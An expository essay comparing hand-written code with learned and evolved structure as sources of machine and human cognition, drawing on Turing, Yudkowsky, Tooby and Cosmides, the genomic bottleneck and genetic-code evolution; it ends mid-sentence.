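# Hand-written code and learned or evolved structure as routes to machine cognition

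## Two ways to give a machine an ability

Artificial intelligence is the attempt to make machines do things that require a mind in people, such as recognising an object or holding a conversation. A programmer can give a machine such an ability in two ways. The first is to work out how to do the task and write the steps as code. The second is to write a more general procedure that learns from examples or selects among many trial designs, and let it build the structure that does the task. Most working systems combine the two, and researchers have argued about the right mixture since the first electronic computers.

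Recognizing a butterfly in a photograph is a convenient example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a theoretical paper on what a general intelligence would have to consist of. People do this so easily that they rarely notice there is anything to explain.

### Rules about wings

A program is a list of exact instructions that a computer carries out. A programmer who writes butterfly recognition by hand starts with what people can say about butterflies. They have four broad wings, often brightly colored, and antennae that end in small knobs, while most moths have feathery or tapering antennae. The programmer turns these facts into rules of the form "if this holds, conclude that". For example, if an object has four broad wings and knobbed antennae, the program labels it BUTTERFLY.

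The label is a symbol, a token that the program can store, copy and compare. In the older AI programs that Yudkowsky had in mind, a symbol was typically a name in the programming language Lisp. It had no inner parts, and its supposed meaning lay in its links to other names, such as INSECT or FLOWER. An expert system is a program with many rules that use such symbols, usually drawn from interviews with specialists, and a procedure that chains the rules together until it reaches a conclusion.

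But a photograph reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, none of them labelled "wing". The programmer therefore needs further rules to find wings among patches of colour, and more rules for a butterfly that has its wings shut, is half hidden by a leaf, or is seen from below.

### A category from examples

The other route usually uses a neural network, a large formula built from simple units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next units. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 points supplies 120,000 input numbers, and a single final unit produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, which the engineers treat as the probability that the picture contains a butterfly. The parameters start out random, so *p* is useless as an estimate at first.

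Training is the process that adjusts them. It needs a collection of pictures that people have sorted into butterflies and other things, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. A common choice is −ln *p* when the picture does show a butterfly and −ln(1 − *p*) when it does not. If the network gives a real butterfly a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.9 it would be about 0.11. Calculus then gives, for every parameter *w*, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss *L*, and the training program takes a small step that way:

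*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over thousands or millions of pictures. Nobody writes a rule about wings. If a group of units in the finished network responds to wings, it is because that response lowered the loss.

Examples alone never determine what a system should learn from them. If every butterfly in the collection sits on a flower, "contains a butterfly" and "contains a flower" fit the examples equally well, and only something outside the examples can favour one over the other. A learning system's inductive bias is the set of built-in assumptions that make it prefer some solutions to others. For example, many image networks apply the same small detector at every position in the picture, which amounts to assuming that a butterfly looks the same wherever it appears. A person built in that assumption, so the network doesn't have to learn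 each position separately.

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) describes a trade-off in which a stronger bias makes a system learn faster but narrows the range of things it can learn. He presents this as one of the standard arguments against a machine that could improve itself without limit, though he concludes that the case for such a machine is more persuasive.

### Evolved, learned and written structure

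According to Yudkowsky, natural selection gave human vision circuitry for edges, shading, motion and the constancy of colour under changing light, and a system that forms visual categories, but nothing specific to butterflies. A child forms that category from stored experiences of seeing a few butterflies. Selection does sometimes supply ready-made visual instincts, but Yudkowsky thinks they make up a tiny fraction of visual knowledge, since modern people recognise a vast number of things that had no counterpart in their ancestors' world.

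A person's ability to recognise a butterfly has two sources. Selection among genes built the visual circuitry over many generations, and the person learned the category "butterfly" within one lifetime. Software adds a third source, a designer who writes structure for a purpose.

The word "hardwired" tends to blur the difference between evolved structure and hand-written code, because it means only that something is in place before learning starts. Yudkowsky uses it in this broad sense when he divides mental content into the hardwired, the learned and the invented, where invented content is the thoughts a mind puts together on the spot and then discards. He is sorting structure by when it arises. Sorting it by origin instead would separate genes from code, which matters because selection and programmers build in different ways.

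The border between evolved and learned structure is also unclear. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (2006) gives the example of a person raised in total darkness, who would end up blind. The genes specify a way of growing that relies on light and goes wrong without it, so the blindness does not show that daylight contains the plan of the visual cortex. Experience is necessary, but the genes still determine how the growing brain uses it.

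A trained network has structure from all three sources: hand-written code, learning and evolution, though calling part of it evolved needs some qualification. People write the arrangement of the units, the loss and the rule for adjusting parameters, and they choose and label the pictures. Training sets the values of the parameters. The design is also shaped by selection, because researchers try many arrangements, keep those that score well and vary them again. Some use a program to do the varying and selecting. The network also inherits something from biological evolution indirectly, since the people who label the pictures rely on eyes that evolved.

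People disagree about whether the researchers' trial and error should be called evolution. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky objects to using that word for both natural selection and the work of intelligent designers, because selection is blind and has to play everything out in reality, while a designer can reason about what would happen. He grants that the two have some concepts in common. A network's architecture can therefore fairly be called "selected", as long as nobody takes this to mean that the selection was blind. The claim that a network learned to recognise butterflies by itself is true of little more than its parameters.

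### Turing's choice

The choice between writing an ability and growing it is nearly as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine exchanges typed messages with a human judge and tries to pass for a person. Near the end of the paper, he asked how anyone could get a machine to do this. He expected the difficulty to be finding the right program rather than building the hardware. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for a machine to do satisfactorily on the test, about half of what he gave as the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

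Turing first considered writing the adult mind directly. He estimated that some sixty workers, each matching his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, could do it in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". They would produce roughly 1.1 billion digits in that time, provided that they never took a day off. Turing wrote that a faster method seemed desirable.

Turing proposed a faster method, which was to write a program that imitates a child's mind and then teach it, rather than imitate an adult mind directly. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child.

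The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can usually think of a change that would fix it, rather than waiting for one to arise by chance.

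Turing also saw that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments conveys little information, because the amount is limited by how many are given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing at the words, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language as well. He had experimented with one child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

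Building a machine that learns still involves writing some code by hand, so the designer must decide what to write and what to leave to learning. Turing noted that opinions might differ on whether to keep the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference at the outset. He also expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil, whereas someone programming an ordinary calculation aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every step.

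Hall estimated that bringing up the child machine would take less than one per cent of the labour of direct programming, though he suspected that a billion bits was too low an estimate for the adult mind. He also judged that AI had spent the intervening half-century almost entirely on direct programming, and that it was about to produce the equivalent of a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow. That account is a little too simple, because the field had also tried to build machines that learn, and those attempts had stalled. Hall's own history includes a steady run of them, from the self-improvement item in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference to Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well and then stopped making progress. Since Hall wrote, trained networks have taken over most of the field, which fits what the computer scientist Richard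 Sutton has called the "bitter lesson" for researchers who build in their own knowledge.

### Yudkowsky's paper and what he later dropped

Turing hoped that a child's mind contained little mechanism. Yudkowsky believed instead that evolution has already built most of what makes a human mind into the child, and he blamed blank-slate thinking for much of AI's lack of progress.

In April 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, announced an online draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* on a mailing list. He wrote it as a chapter for a book to be called *Real AI*, which came out five years later as Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Although the chapter's printed date is 2007, its ideas date from 2002, well before the rise of today's networks.

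The paper presents a theory without a built system. It divides a mind into five levels, each resting on the one below: code (in a human, nerve cells), sensory modalities such as sight, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation. For example, sight provides edges and colours, "butterfly" is a concept, "the butterfly is on the window" is a thought, and working out how to get it outside without hurting it is deliberation. Yudkowsky accepted hand-written code for the sensory level but considered special-purpose code for the levels above it a basic flaw.

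The paper also contrasts human designers with natural selection, which has no foresight and adds a part only if it is immediately useful. A human designer can plan several parts together for a purpose years away. Yudkowsky therefore called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

Four years later Eric Baum, who wrote the book *What Is Thought?*, contacted Yudkowsky about the paper, and Yudkowsky's reply contains the case of the person raised in darkness. He said that many of his opinions had changed, but that he still thought the paper was a decent hypothesis about the evolutionary psychology of human general intelligence, and he stressed the word "human". He also stood by its distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a process of roughly constant intelligence improves a stock of content, as natural selection does with genes or human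 brains do with culture. In strong self-improvement, the improvements also make the process itself more intelligent. The paper had described a self-improving AI as strongly self-improving by definition, but he now wrote only that he thought it should be possible to construct some minds of that sort.

He gave up "complexity" as an explanation. The paper had insisted that intelligence is deep and complex. By 2006 he held that calling a process complex, without knowing specifically how it is complex, explains no more than calling it magic, because the word does not rule out any observation. He called his earlier view "the right mistake to make at the time" because it had led him to read widely.

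Yudkowsky still believed in the evolved machinery. He wrote that the advice people give each other about how to think works like a sequence of levers on an enormous machine that no human built. A chimpanzee given the same teaching lacks most of the parts that the levers move. Kanzi, a bonobo that learned to communicate with symbols, had picked up some interesting parts of human thinking but was not ready for college. Similar teaching leads to very different results in different brains, which counts against a nearly blank notebook but does not establish how large the mechanism is. Yudkowsky conceded in the same message that selection can store only about one bit of information in the genome per generation, and that a good deal of human mental software might well be cultural.

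In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky retracted more of his earlier position. He wrote that in 2002 he had believed he was writing about AI when he was describing the human mind. Emil Gilliam, who read the draft at the time, had asked whether he was keeping too close to the human pattern. Yudkowsky had answered that engineers could not understand a completely alien design well enough to build one, but he came to regard that answer as an excuse. He wrote that people who do not understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

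## Complex functional adaptations: what natural selection built in human minds

Yudkowsky came to doubt his 2002 paper as an account of AI but kept it as a hypothesis about human minds. That hypothesis depends on the evolutionary psychology concept of a complex functional adaptation, an evolved system of many interdependent parts, built by many genes, that exists because it did something useful for its bearers. The eye is the usual example. Yudkowsky took the concept from *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who usually write "complex adaptation". They argued against the view, common in the social sciences, that the newborn mind is a general-purpose learning device and gets its content from the surrounding culture.

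### What counts as an adaptation

Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation by its history. It is a set of inherited properties that develops reliably and recurs across a species. It spread and became standard in the species because it fitted some stable feature of the environment or of the rest of the body in a way that helped its bearers or their relatives reproduce. The lens of the eye, for instance, fits both the way light bends when it enters a new material and the distance to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

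Under this definition, an adaptation doesn't have to be useful now. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a woman, Susan, who salts her eggs, but not in order to have more children. If humans have an evolved liking for salt, it was shaped by how much salt people needed and could find in the Pleistocene, the ice-age period in which most human evolution took place, and it works the same way when salt is plentiful.

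An adaptation need not be complex. Most mammals stop digesting milk sugar after weaning, but in some human populations a change at one position in the DNA keeps the body producing the necessary enzyme. The change spread because it was useful, yet it only adjusts a digestive system that everyone already had.

Some features are by-products of selection for something else. Bone is white because selection favoured calcium salts for their hardness, and those salts happen to be white. Other features spread by chance, which can happen when a mutation makes almost no difference to reproduction.

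The ability to speak English or Kikuyu, a language of Kenya, is a learned skill, not an adaptation. Tooby and Cosmides think the equipment that every child uses to acquire a language is an adaptation. A child who grows up in extreme isolation may never speak, though she started with the same equipment as everyone else.

To tell these cases apart, Tooby and Cosmides use a test from the biologist George Williams, who looked for "evidence of special design". A trait passes if its parts solve a problem too precisely, efficiently and reliably for the match to be luck. The eye passes easily, since the iris widens or narrows as the light changes, the lens changes its curvature to suit the distance, and muscles turn both eyes to the same point. Drift and other accidents can also preserve a change, but they do so whether or not it works, so they could produce all this only by coincidence.

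### How interlocking parts accumulate

Such a system could arise in steps, even though a lens is no use without a retina, because the parts did not start in their present form and the early ones worked without the later ones. Tooby and Cosmides begin with a nerve ending that happened to respond to light. An animal that can tell light from shadow already has an advantage, and a change that lets it detect roughly where the light comes from adds to it. Tooby and Cosmides cite the biologist Ernst Mayr's count that eyes have evolved independently more than forty times.

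Since selection has no foresight, each change has to pay when it appears. Its value also depends on which other genes are common, and Yudkowsky therefore counts those genes as part of its environment. Suppose that a gene B builds a crude lens. It raises the number of offspring by 2 per cent in animals that have a light-sensitive patch, and lowers it by 0.5 per cent in animals that don't, because they grow useless tissue. If a fraction *p* of the population has the patch, B's average effect is

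*p* × 2% − (1 − *p*) × 0.5%

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.2. If 5 per cent of the animals have the patch, carriers of B have about 0.4 per cent fewer offspring on average, and B dies out. If 95 per cent have it, carriers have about 1.9 per cent more, and B spreads.

Once B is common, a change to the patch that works only behind a lens can spread too. After many rounds, every part depends on the others, although no step required two new parts at once. Selection also can only modify what already exists, a limit that human engineers can escape.

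### One birth in 3,125

Complex adaptations should also be nearly universal within a species. Yudkowsky's illustration has five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each is present in 20 per cent of the population. If individuals inherit the genes independently, the chance that one of them has a complete eye is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125

Even the lucky animal would rarely pass on its eye, because sexual reproduction breaks up the set of genes. If the animal carries one copy of each of the five genes and mates with an animal that has none of them, each offspring has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of inheriting all five. Selection can do little to make the genes more common, because they are rarely useful to their carriers. Only 1 in 625 carriers of the lens gene has the other four genes needed for an eye.

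Yudkowsky describes this as a simplified world. In it, a single gene builds each part, the genes lie far enough apart on the chromosomes to be inherited independently, and four parts without the fifth give no benefit. He also treats 20 per cent as the share of individuals who have each part, although animals carry two copies of most genes. If 20 per cent were the share of working copies and one copy were enough, 36 per cent of individuals would have each part, and a complete eye would appear about once in 165 births. If both copies had to work, it would appear about once in ten million births.

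The exact figure matters little, because real organs need far more than five genes. Even if each of 100 necessary genes were present in 99 per cent of people, only about 37 per cent would have the full set. The assumption that every part is necessary matters much more. Where each gene adds a little on its own, as with height, genes can vary freely between people without any loss of function.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) applied the argument to personality in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. People differ genetically in thousands of ways, but on this view the differences mostly affect the strength or setting of parts that everyone has. An inherited difference in personality could not be a separate complex strategy with its own set of genes. Tooby and Cosmides attribute most such differences to mutations, or to side effects of selection for biochemical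 variety, which protects against infections.

Two complex designs can still coexist in one species if all its members carry the genes for both and a switch determines which one develops. In ants, for example, diet determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen.

Anyone can check that the body's basic design is universal, because a page of *Gray's Anatomy* describes people from every part of the world. Tooby and Cosmides admit that nobody can yet observe psychological adaptations in this way. The claim that mental machinery is universal therefore rests largely on an inference from genetics, which holds only for abilities that actually consist of many necessary parts.

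### Hearts and hawk detectors

Some evolved parts are specialised for a problem in the outside world, such as the "hawk detector" in the rabbit's retina and the cells in the frog's retina that respond to bugs. Others are specialised for a job inside the organism. Yudkowsky's example is the heart, which supplies the body with oxygen. A hunter needs a heart to run down prey, but the heart is not specialised for hunting, since a person who lost it would lose much more than the ability to hunt.

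A mind might have many specialised parts but very few devoted to particular problems in the world. Circuits for storing memories or for colour constancy, for example, serve many different tasks. Yudkowsky expected general intelligence to consist of many such parts working together. Tooby and Cosmides's examples tend to be mechanisms for particular problems, such as choosing a mate, sexual jealousy and keeping track of social bargains. Evidence that the brain has specialised parts does not on its own support the existence of these mechanisms, because the parts could each serve many tasks.

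### Faces or expertise

It can be hard to tell whether a brain region's function is inherited or learned. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named the fusiform face area, a small region on the underside of the brain, in 1997 because it responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. On one account, it is specialised for faces, largely by inheritance. On the other, it distinguishes the members of any category of similar-looking things once a person has had enough practice, and nearly everyone has practised with faces. Yudkowsky cited evidence for the second account when he warned designers of artificial vision not to dismiss this region as a human peculiarity.

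The case for expertise began with behavioural evidence. Turning a picture upside down harms recognition of faces more than of most other objects. Diamond and Carey found a similar loss in dog experts looking at upside-down dogs, according to a 2013 review, *Beyond perceptual expertise*, though other researchers later failed to reproduce it. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues then used brain scans and found that the face area responded to cars in car experts, to birds in bird experts, and to Greebles, a family of artificial objects, in people who had trained to tell them apart. A 2014 article, *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research*, lists similar results for chess and for Digimon cartoon characters.

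Much of this evidence has since been questioned. Another 2013 review, *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, describes experiments suggesting that the Greebles activated the area because they have face-like features. Grill-Spector and colleagues also partly retracted a high-resolution study that had found responses to other objects inside the area. But newer scans, which measure one-millimetre cubes of tissue, have again linked the area to expertise or found several centres in it with different preferences. A 2023 study, *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles…*, re-examined whether the Greebles' effect comes from training or from their likeness to faces. *Are All Types of Expertise Created Equal?* (2013) reports that car experts rely on different scales of visual detail for cars and for faces. That makes a single shared process less likely, although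 two processes could still use the same tissue.

Studies of early experience distinguish the two accounts better. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) notes that infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing any faces preferred them when they first saw them. But Arcaro and colleagues (2017) found that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective patches, though they did develop patches for hands. *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* (2023) reports that faces encoded as sounds activated the left face area in people who had been blind from early life. The volunteers had also trained on houses and shapes, so practice alone does not easily explain the result.

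These results suggest that inherited wiring makes one piece of cortex likely to specialise in faces, and that experience determines how far it does so and which people someone can recognise. An adult bird-watcher may well use part of it to recognise birds.

### The argument over modules

In psychology, a module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of problem. The philosopher David Buller summarises the strong version of evolutionary psychology as the claim that the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of genetically specified modules, each an adaptation to a particular problem. Tooby and Cosmides also allow for some general-purpose mechanisms, but they think these are too weak to do most of what people do.

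Vision is their best evidence. Many different scenes can produce the same pattern of light on the retina, so no procedure can recover the scene unless it assumes certain regularities in the world. They argue that social life poses equally specific problems, and they use Hamilton's rule to define one. A tendency to help a relative can spread when

*C* < *r* × *B*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *B* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is the chance that the two share a given gene by descent. Selection favours giving up one offspring so that a full sibling has three more, because *r* is 1/2 and 1 is less than 1.5. For a first cousin *r* is 1/8, so selection disfavours the same sacrifice. To follow the rule, an animal needs some way to recognise its relatives, such as remembering who nursed from the same mother. It could hardly learn the rule by trial and error, since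 the effect on its descendants comes too late for it to learn from.

Zador argues that an animal that learns well must have some bias built in, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learning method does badly on some kinds of data. But a few broad biases would meet that requirement as well as a thousand modules would.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the idea of modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), but he rejected this extension of it. His modules were fast, automatic systems for tasks such as seeing and parsing sentences, with little access to what else a person knows. Forming a belief is different, because almost any fact might be relevant. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he added that a module for detecting cheats would need another mechanism to recognise which situations involve a social bargain, and that this mechanism would have to be less specialised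 than the module. Defenders reply that no such mechanism is needed if every module has access to the same information and reacts only to the kind that fits it, much as an enzyme reacts only with certain molecules. This answers the second objection, but it does not explain how people weigh evidence from unrelated areas of life.

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised a broader objection in 1979, accusing other biologists of wrongly assuming a purpose for every trait. They compared this to misunderstanding the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over where arches meet under a dome. The mosaics in these spaces are so fine that a visitor might think the architect built the arches to make room for them. Lewontin later suggested that human cognition might be a side effect of a larger brain, which could have evolved for other reasons.

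Tooby and Cosmides answer that a side effect should solve a problem no better than chance would, which rules out vision as a spandrel. This argument is convincing for vision but weaker for jealousy or social bargaining, and they concede that only perception and language had been studied enough, and in the right way, to show such high-quality design. Part of their evidence for language was that engineers had tried and failed to build machines that could understand and produce speech. That evidence no longer holds, because trained networks now do both. Networks learn from far more text and speech than any child hears, so their success doesn't explain how children learn. It does show that an ability can look intricately designed even when no one built in a module for it.

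Brain imaging has produced another difficulty. In a 2010 review of what he called neural reuse, Michael Anderson argued that most brain regions take part in many different kinds of task. Reading is an especially awkward case because writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for a reading organ to have evolved, yet literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds to written words, in much the same place in each person. Schooling can therefore produce a specialised patch of cortex in a predictable location. Tooby and Cosmides define a mental mechanism by what it does with information, and they point out that after some early brain injuries other neurons take over the lost function. Their theory is therefore compatible with shared regions, but a bright spot on a scan no longer counts as good evidence for a module.

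To test how far a brain region's function depends on its input, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the brain's relay station for hearing. The auditory cortex then received visual signals, and its cells came to respond to edges at particular angles, in a map that resembled the one in visual cortex but was less orderly. In 2000 the group reported that the ferrets could use this cortex to detect lights and responded to them as lights rather than sounds.

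This is strong evidence against a complete program for vision written into one piece of cortex, but it does not mean the cortex is a blank slate. Zador observes that visual and auditory cortex start with similar wiring, which suggests a common inherited circuit that can process several kinds of signal. Inherited wiring also normally delivers the right signals to that circuit. Such a general-purpose circuit is itself an evolved part, specialised for an internal function.

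### The genomic bottleneck

The size of the genome limits how much of this structure genes could specify directly. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which would take 302², or about 90,000, bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, so the table would fit many times over.

Humans are in a very different position. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ chemical letters of four kinds. Each letter carries two bits, so the total is 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections, or synapses. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need

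10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every gene did nothing but wire the brain. Zador calls the gap six orders of magnitude, slightly more than his own figures give. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper he co-wrote, puts it at five to six orders of magnitude.

*Lost in translation*, an article on the differences between individual brains, uses a lower estimate of 10¹⁴ bits for the brain, still about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. It infers that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone, which would undermine the universality argument. The figures rule out an inherited list of connections but not a common design, because a short rule can produce a large structure. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies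 a grid of any size. Two brains can also differ in their fine wiring and still do the same thing, as the word processor WordStar did on different machines, in Tooby and Cosmides's comparison.

Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it may be useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are more likely to work in new situations. Many animals do inherit elaborate abilities. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

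Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small code could carry a useful skill. They used a network with 636,010 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, and a second, much smaller network that stood in for the genome. Each unit of the large network had a label of ten binary digits. The small network took the labels of two units and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle 500 times. In effect they were looking for a genome *G* that made the following quantity small:

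*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + γ*H*(*G*)

*E*₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, *H* is the size of the genome, and γ sets the strength of the penalty on that size.

When the small network had 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, the large network recognised 94 per cent of new digits at "birth", compared with 98 per cent after ordinary training from a random start. At 1,038-fold compression, it still recognised 79 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the connections, accuracy fell to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the skill lay in the pattern of the wiring.

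An inherited skill did not make the networks better learners in general. Networks that began with a code for digits learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than networks that began with random connections. In a larger network for colour photographs, the compressed code gave a better start, but learning then followed the same curve as before. Transfer worked best for the first two layers, the ones closest to the image. When the researchers reused only those layers to read house numbers, the compressed version learned faster than a direct copy of the original connections. Reusing the last two layers slowed learning. Shuvaev and colleagues see a parallel in animals, whose early visual processing is similar across species while the later stages are more specialised.

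The experiment shows that a compact code can produce a ready-made skill, but not how brains do it. The compression factor was in the hundreds rather than the hundreds of thousands, and the researchers let what a network learned in its "lifetime" alter its genome, which does not happen in biological evolution. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) acknowledges that it is still unknown how real development turns a genome into circuits suited to particular tasks.

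### How much is evolved

A single ability can't be divided into innate and learned percentages, because every part of it needs both genes and experience. But we can ask which of its features would have turned out the same in a different life. A rat pup forms a map of its surroundings the first time it leaves the nest, using cells that each become active in a particular place. The tendency to make such maps is innate, but the rat forms a new map for every place it explores.

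Human abilities seem to follow the same pattern, though learning accounts for an unusually large share of them. Zador calls humans an outlier because they take so long to mature, whereas a colt can walk within hours and a spider is born ready to hunt. The genome has to encode the whole body in less than a gigabyte, so it has little room for the particular faces, words and kinds of butterfly that an adult knows. A child has to learn those, using mental machinery that is mostly a product of evolution. How specialised that machinery is for reasoning and social life remains unsettled.

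An artificial network that starts from random parameters has to get from its training data both what a child learns and some of what a child inherits. Zador therefore suggests that training on labelled examples, usually called "supervised learning", could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

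## How a programmer's design differs from an evolved one

Natural selection and programmers can both produce systems of many interdependent parts, but selection can't favour a gene because of what another gene will do later. A programmer, by contrast, can write the code that stores photographs on Monday, when nothing uses it yet, because she plans to write the camera controls on Friday.

A planner can also change several parts at once. The lens gene in the earlier example could not spread until the light-sensitive patch was common, but an engineer would install both together. Copying errors can duplicate or delete whole genes, but such large random changes rarely improve a working animal. A programmer can replace half a program in one revision and expect it to work again after some debugging.

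Yudkowsky thinks a designed mind can develop in a different order from an evolved one. Human ancestors had elaborate systems for sight, memory and movement long before they had general intelligence, because each system had to be useful by itself. A designer could start with a crude version of the whole mind, with parts already designed to work together, and then improve them.

Selection makes up for its lack of foresight with an enormous number of trials. A line of bacteria that divided once a day for three billion years would go through about a trillion generations, with vast numbers of cells alive in each. The genome of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, is one product of such a history, and its four million letters hold only about 8 million bits. Turing estimated that writing an adult mind by hand, with more than a hundred times as many bits, would take 3,000 person-years. His figure may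 be far too low, but people need fewer trials because they can reject most bad ideas without building them.

### Sixty-four codons

The genetic code is an example of something selection can hardly revise. Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, and genes specify their order in groups of three letters, called codons. DNA has four letters, so there are 4³, or 64, codons. These specify only the 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so most amino acids have several codons, and serine has six. American Scientist's *Ode to the Code* puts the number of possible codes at 10⁸³, yet all known life uses the same one with minor variations.

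Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, suggested in 1968 that the code was a "frozen accident". Once a cell's proteins depend on the code, giving one codon a new meaning amounts to a mutation everywhere that codon occurs, as *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness* explains. In *E. coli* each codon occurs in thousands of places, Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. Suppose that a codon occurs in 5,000 places, and that the wrong amino acid is fatal in only one place in a thousand. The chance that the cell survives the change is then

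0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The genetic code is not completely fixed. In the early 1980s biologists found a variant in human mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria have their own tiny genome, in which each codon occurs in far fewer places, so a change in a codon's meaning does less damage. Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern (2017), in *What Froze the Genetic Code?*, acknowledge such variants but describe the code as mostly stable for over three billion years.

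The genetic code is also good in some respects. Many single-letter errors turn a codon into another codon for the same amino acid. The Wilson Quarterly's *King of Codes* describes computer simulations in which the natural code limited errors extremely well compared with up to a million random codes. Selection may have improved the code before so much came to depend on it.

Engineers have since made the kind of change that selection could not. In 2025 Wes Robertson, Jason Chin and their colleagues at a British laboratory produced Syn57, a strain of *E. coli* that uses only 57 of the 64 codons. They replaced every instance of four of the six serine codons, two of the four alanine codons and one of the three stop codons with a synonym. They had to build the whole genome from scratch, with more than 101,000 replacements according to the laboratory's announcement, *Syn57 represents a new chapter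 in the genetic code of life* (2025).

A programmer retires an old function in the same way, by replacing every use of it and then deleting it. Programmers call this refactoring, which means reorganising a program without changing what it does, usually to make later changes easier. Selection cannot favour the first 100,000 replacements because of what the cell could do with the free codons afterwards. *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand* notes that recoded organisms survive but are measurably less fit, so foresight did not make the engineers as good as selection at everything.

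Human designs can also become hard to change, because a designer can refactor freely only while one person or team controls all the parts. Internet addresses, for example, originally had 32 bits, which turned out to be too few. Engineers specified a longer format in the 1990s, but many machines still rely on the old one because their owners gain little by switching before everyone else does.

### Smooth and fragile designs

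Yudkowsky also thinks that hand-written and evolved systems respond differently to small changes. In most hand-written programs, long chains of steps depend on one another and meet at single points of failure, so a small change to the code, the input or the state of the running program usually causes a crash. He calls such code "crystalline". In an evolved system, whose design he calls smooth, a small change usually makes the result only slightly worse, and sometimes slightly better.

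Part of his explanation is that nerve cells are noisy, so a brain has to carry the same information along several channels. But he puts more weight on evolutionary history. A genome reached its present form through a very long series of mutations and new combinations of genes, each of which left a working organism. A design that almost any mutation would ruin could not have lasted through such a series. A programmer instead starts with a goal and works out the code from there. In a slightly different frame of mind, she would probably have written a slightly different program that worked about as well. Her thinking therefore tolerates small changes, but her finished code never had to keep working through a series of them.

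Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, looks for the cause in how a system distributes control. A swarm directed by one drone fails when that drone fails, but if each drone decides for itself, the swarm loses only the drones that are hit. Living cells can adapt individually, but software runs on layers of chips and code that engineers fixed in advance. Bennett supports this with mathematical proofs rather than experiments. If fixed layers were the whole explanation, a history of surviving random changes should make no difference to a program on an ordinary computer.

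A small change can seriously harm an evolved system too. A change to a single letter of DNA causes sickle-cell disease when a child inherits it from both parents. Yudkowsky's claim is about what small changes usually do, so the way to test it is to make many of them at random.

### Random edits to working programs

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, did this with 22 programs, ranging from sorting routines of about 30 lines to widely used tools such as grep, which searches text. They used three kinds of edit: copying a statement to a random place, deleting one, and swapping two. For each kind they made at least 200 edited versions of every program. They worked both on the source code and on the list of machine instructions produced from it. Their measure was

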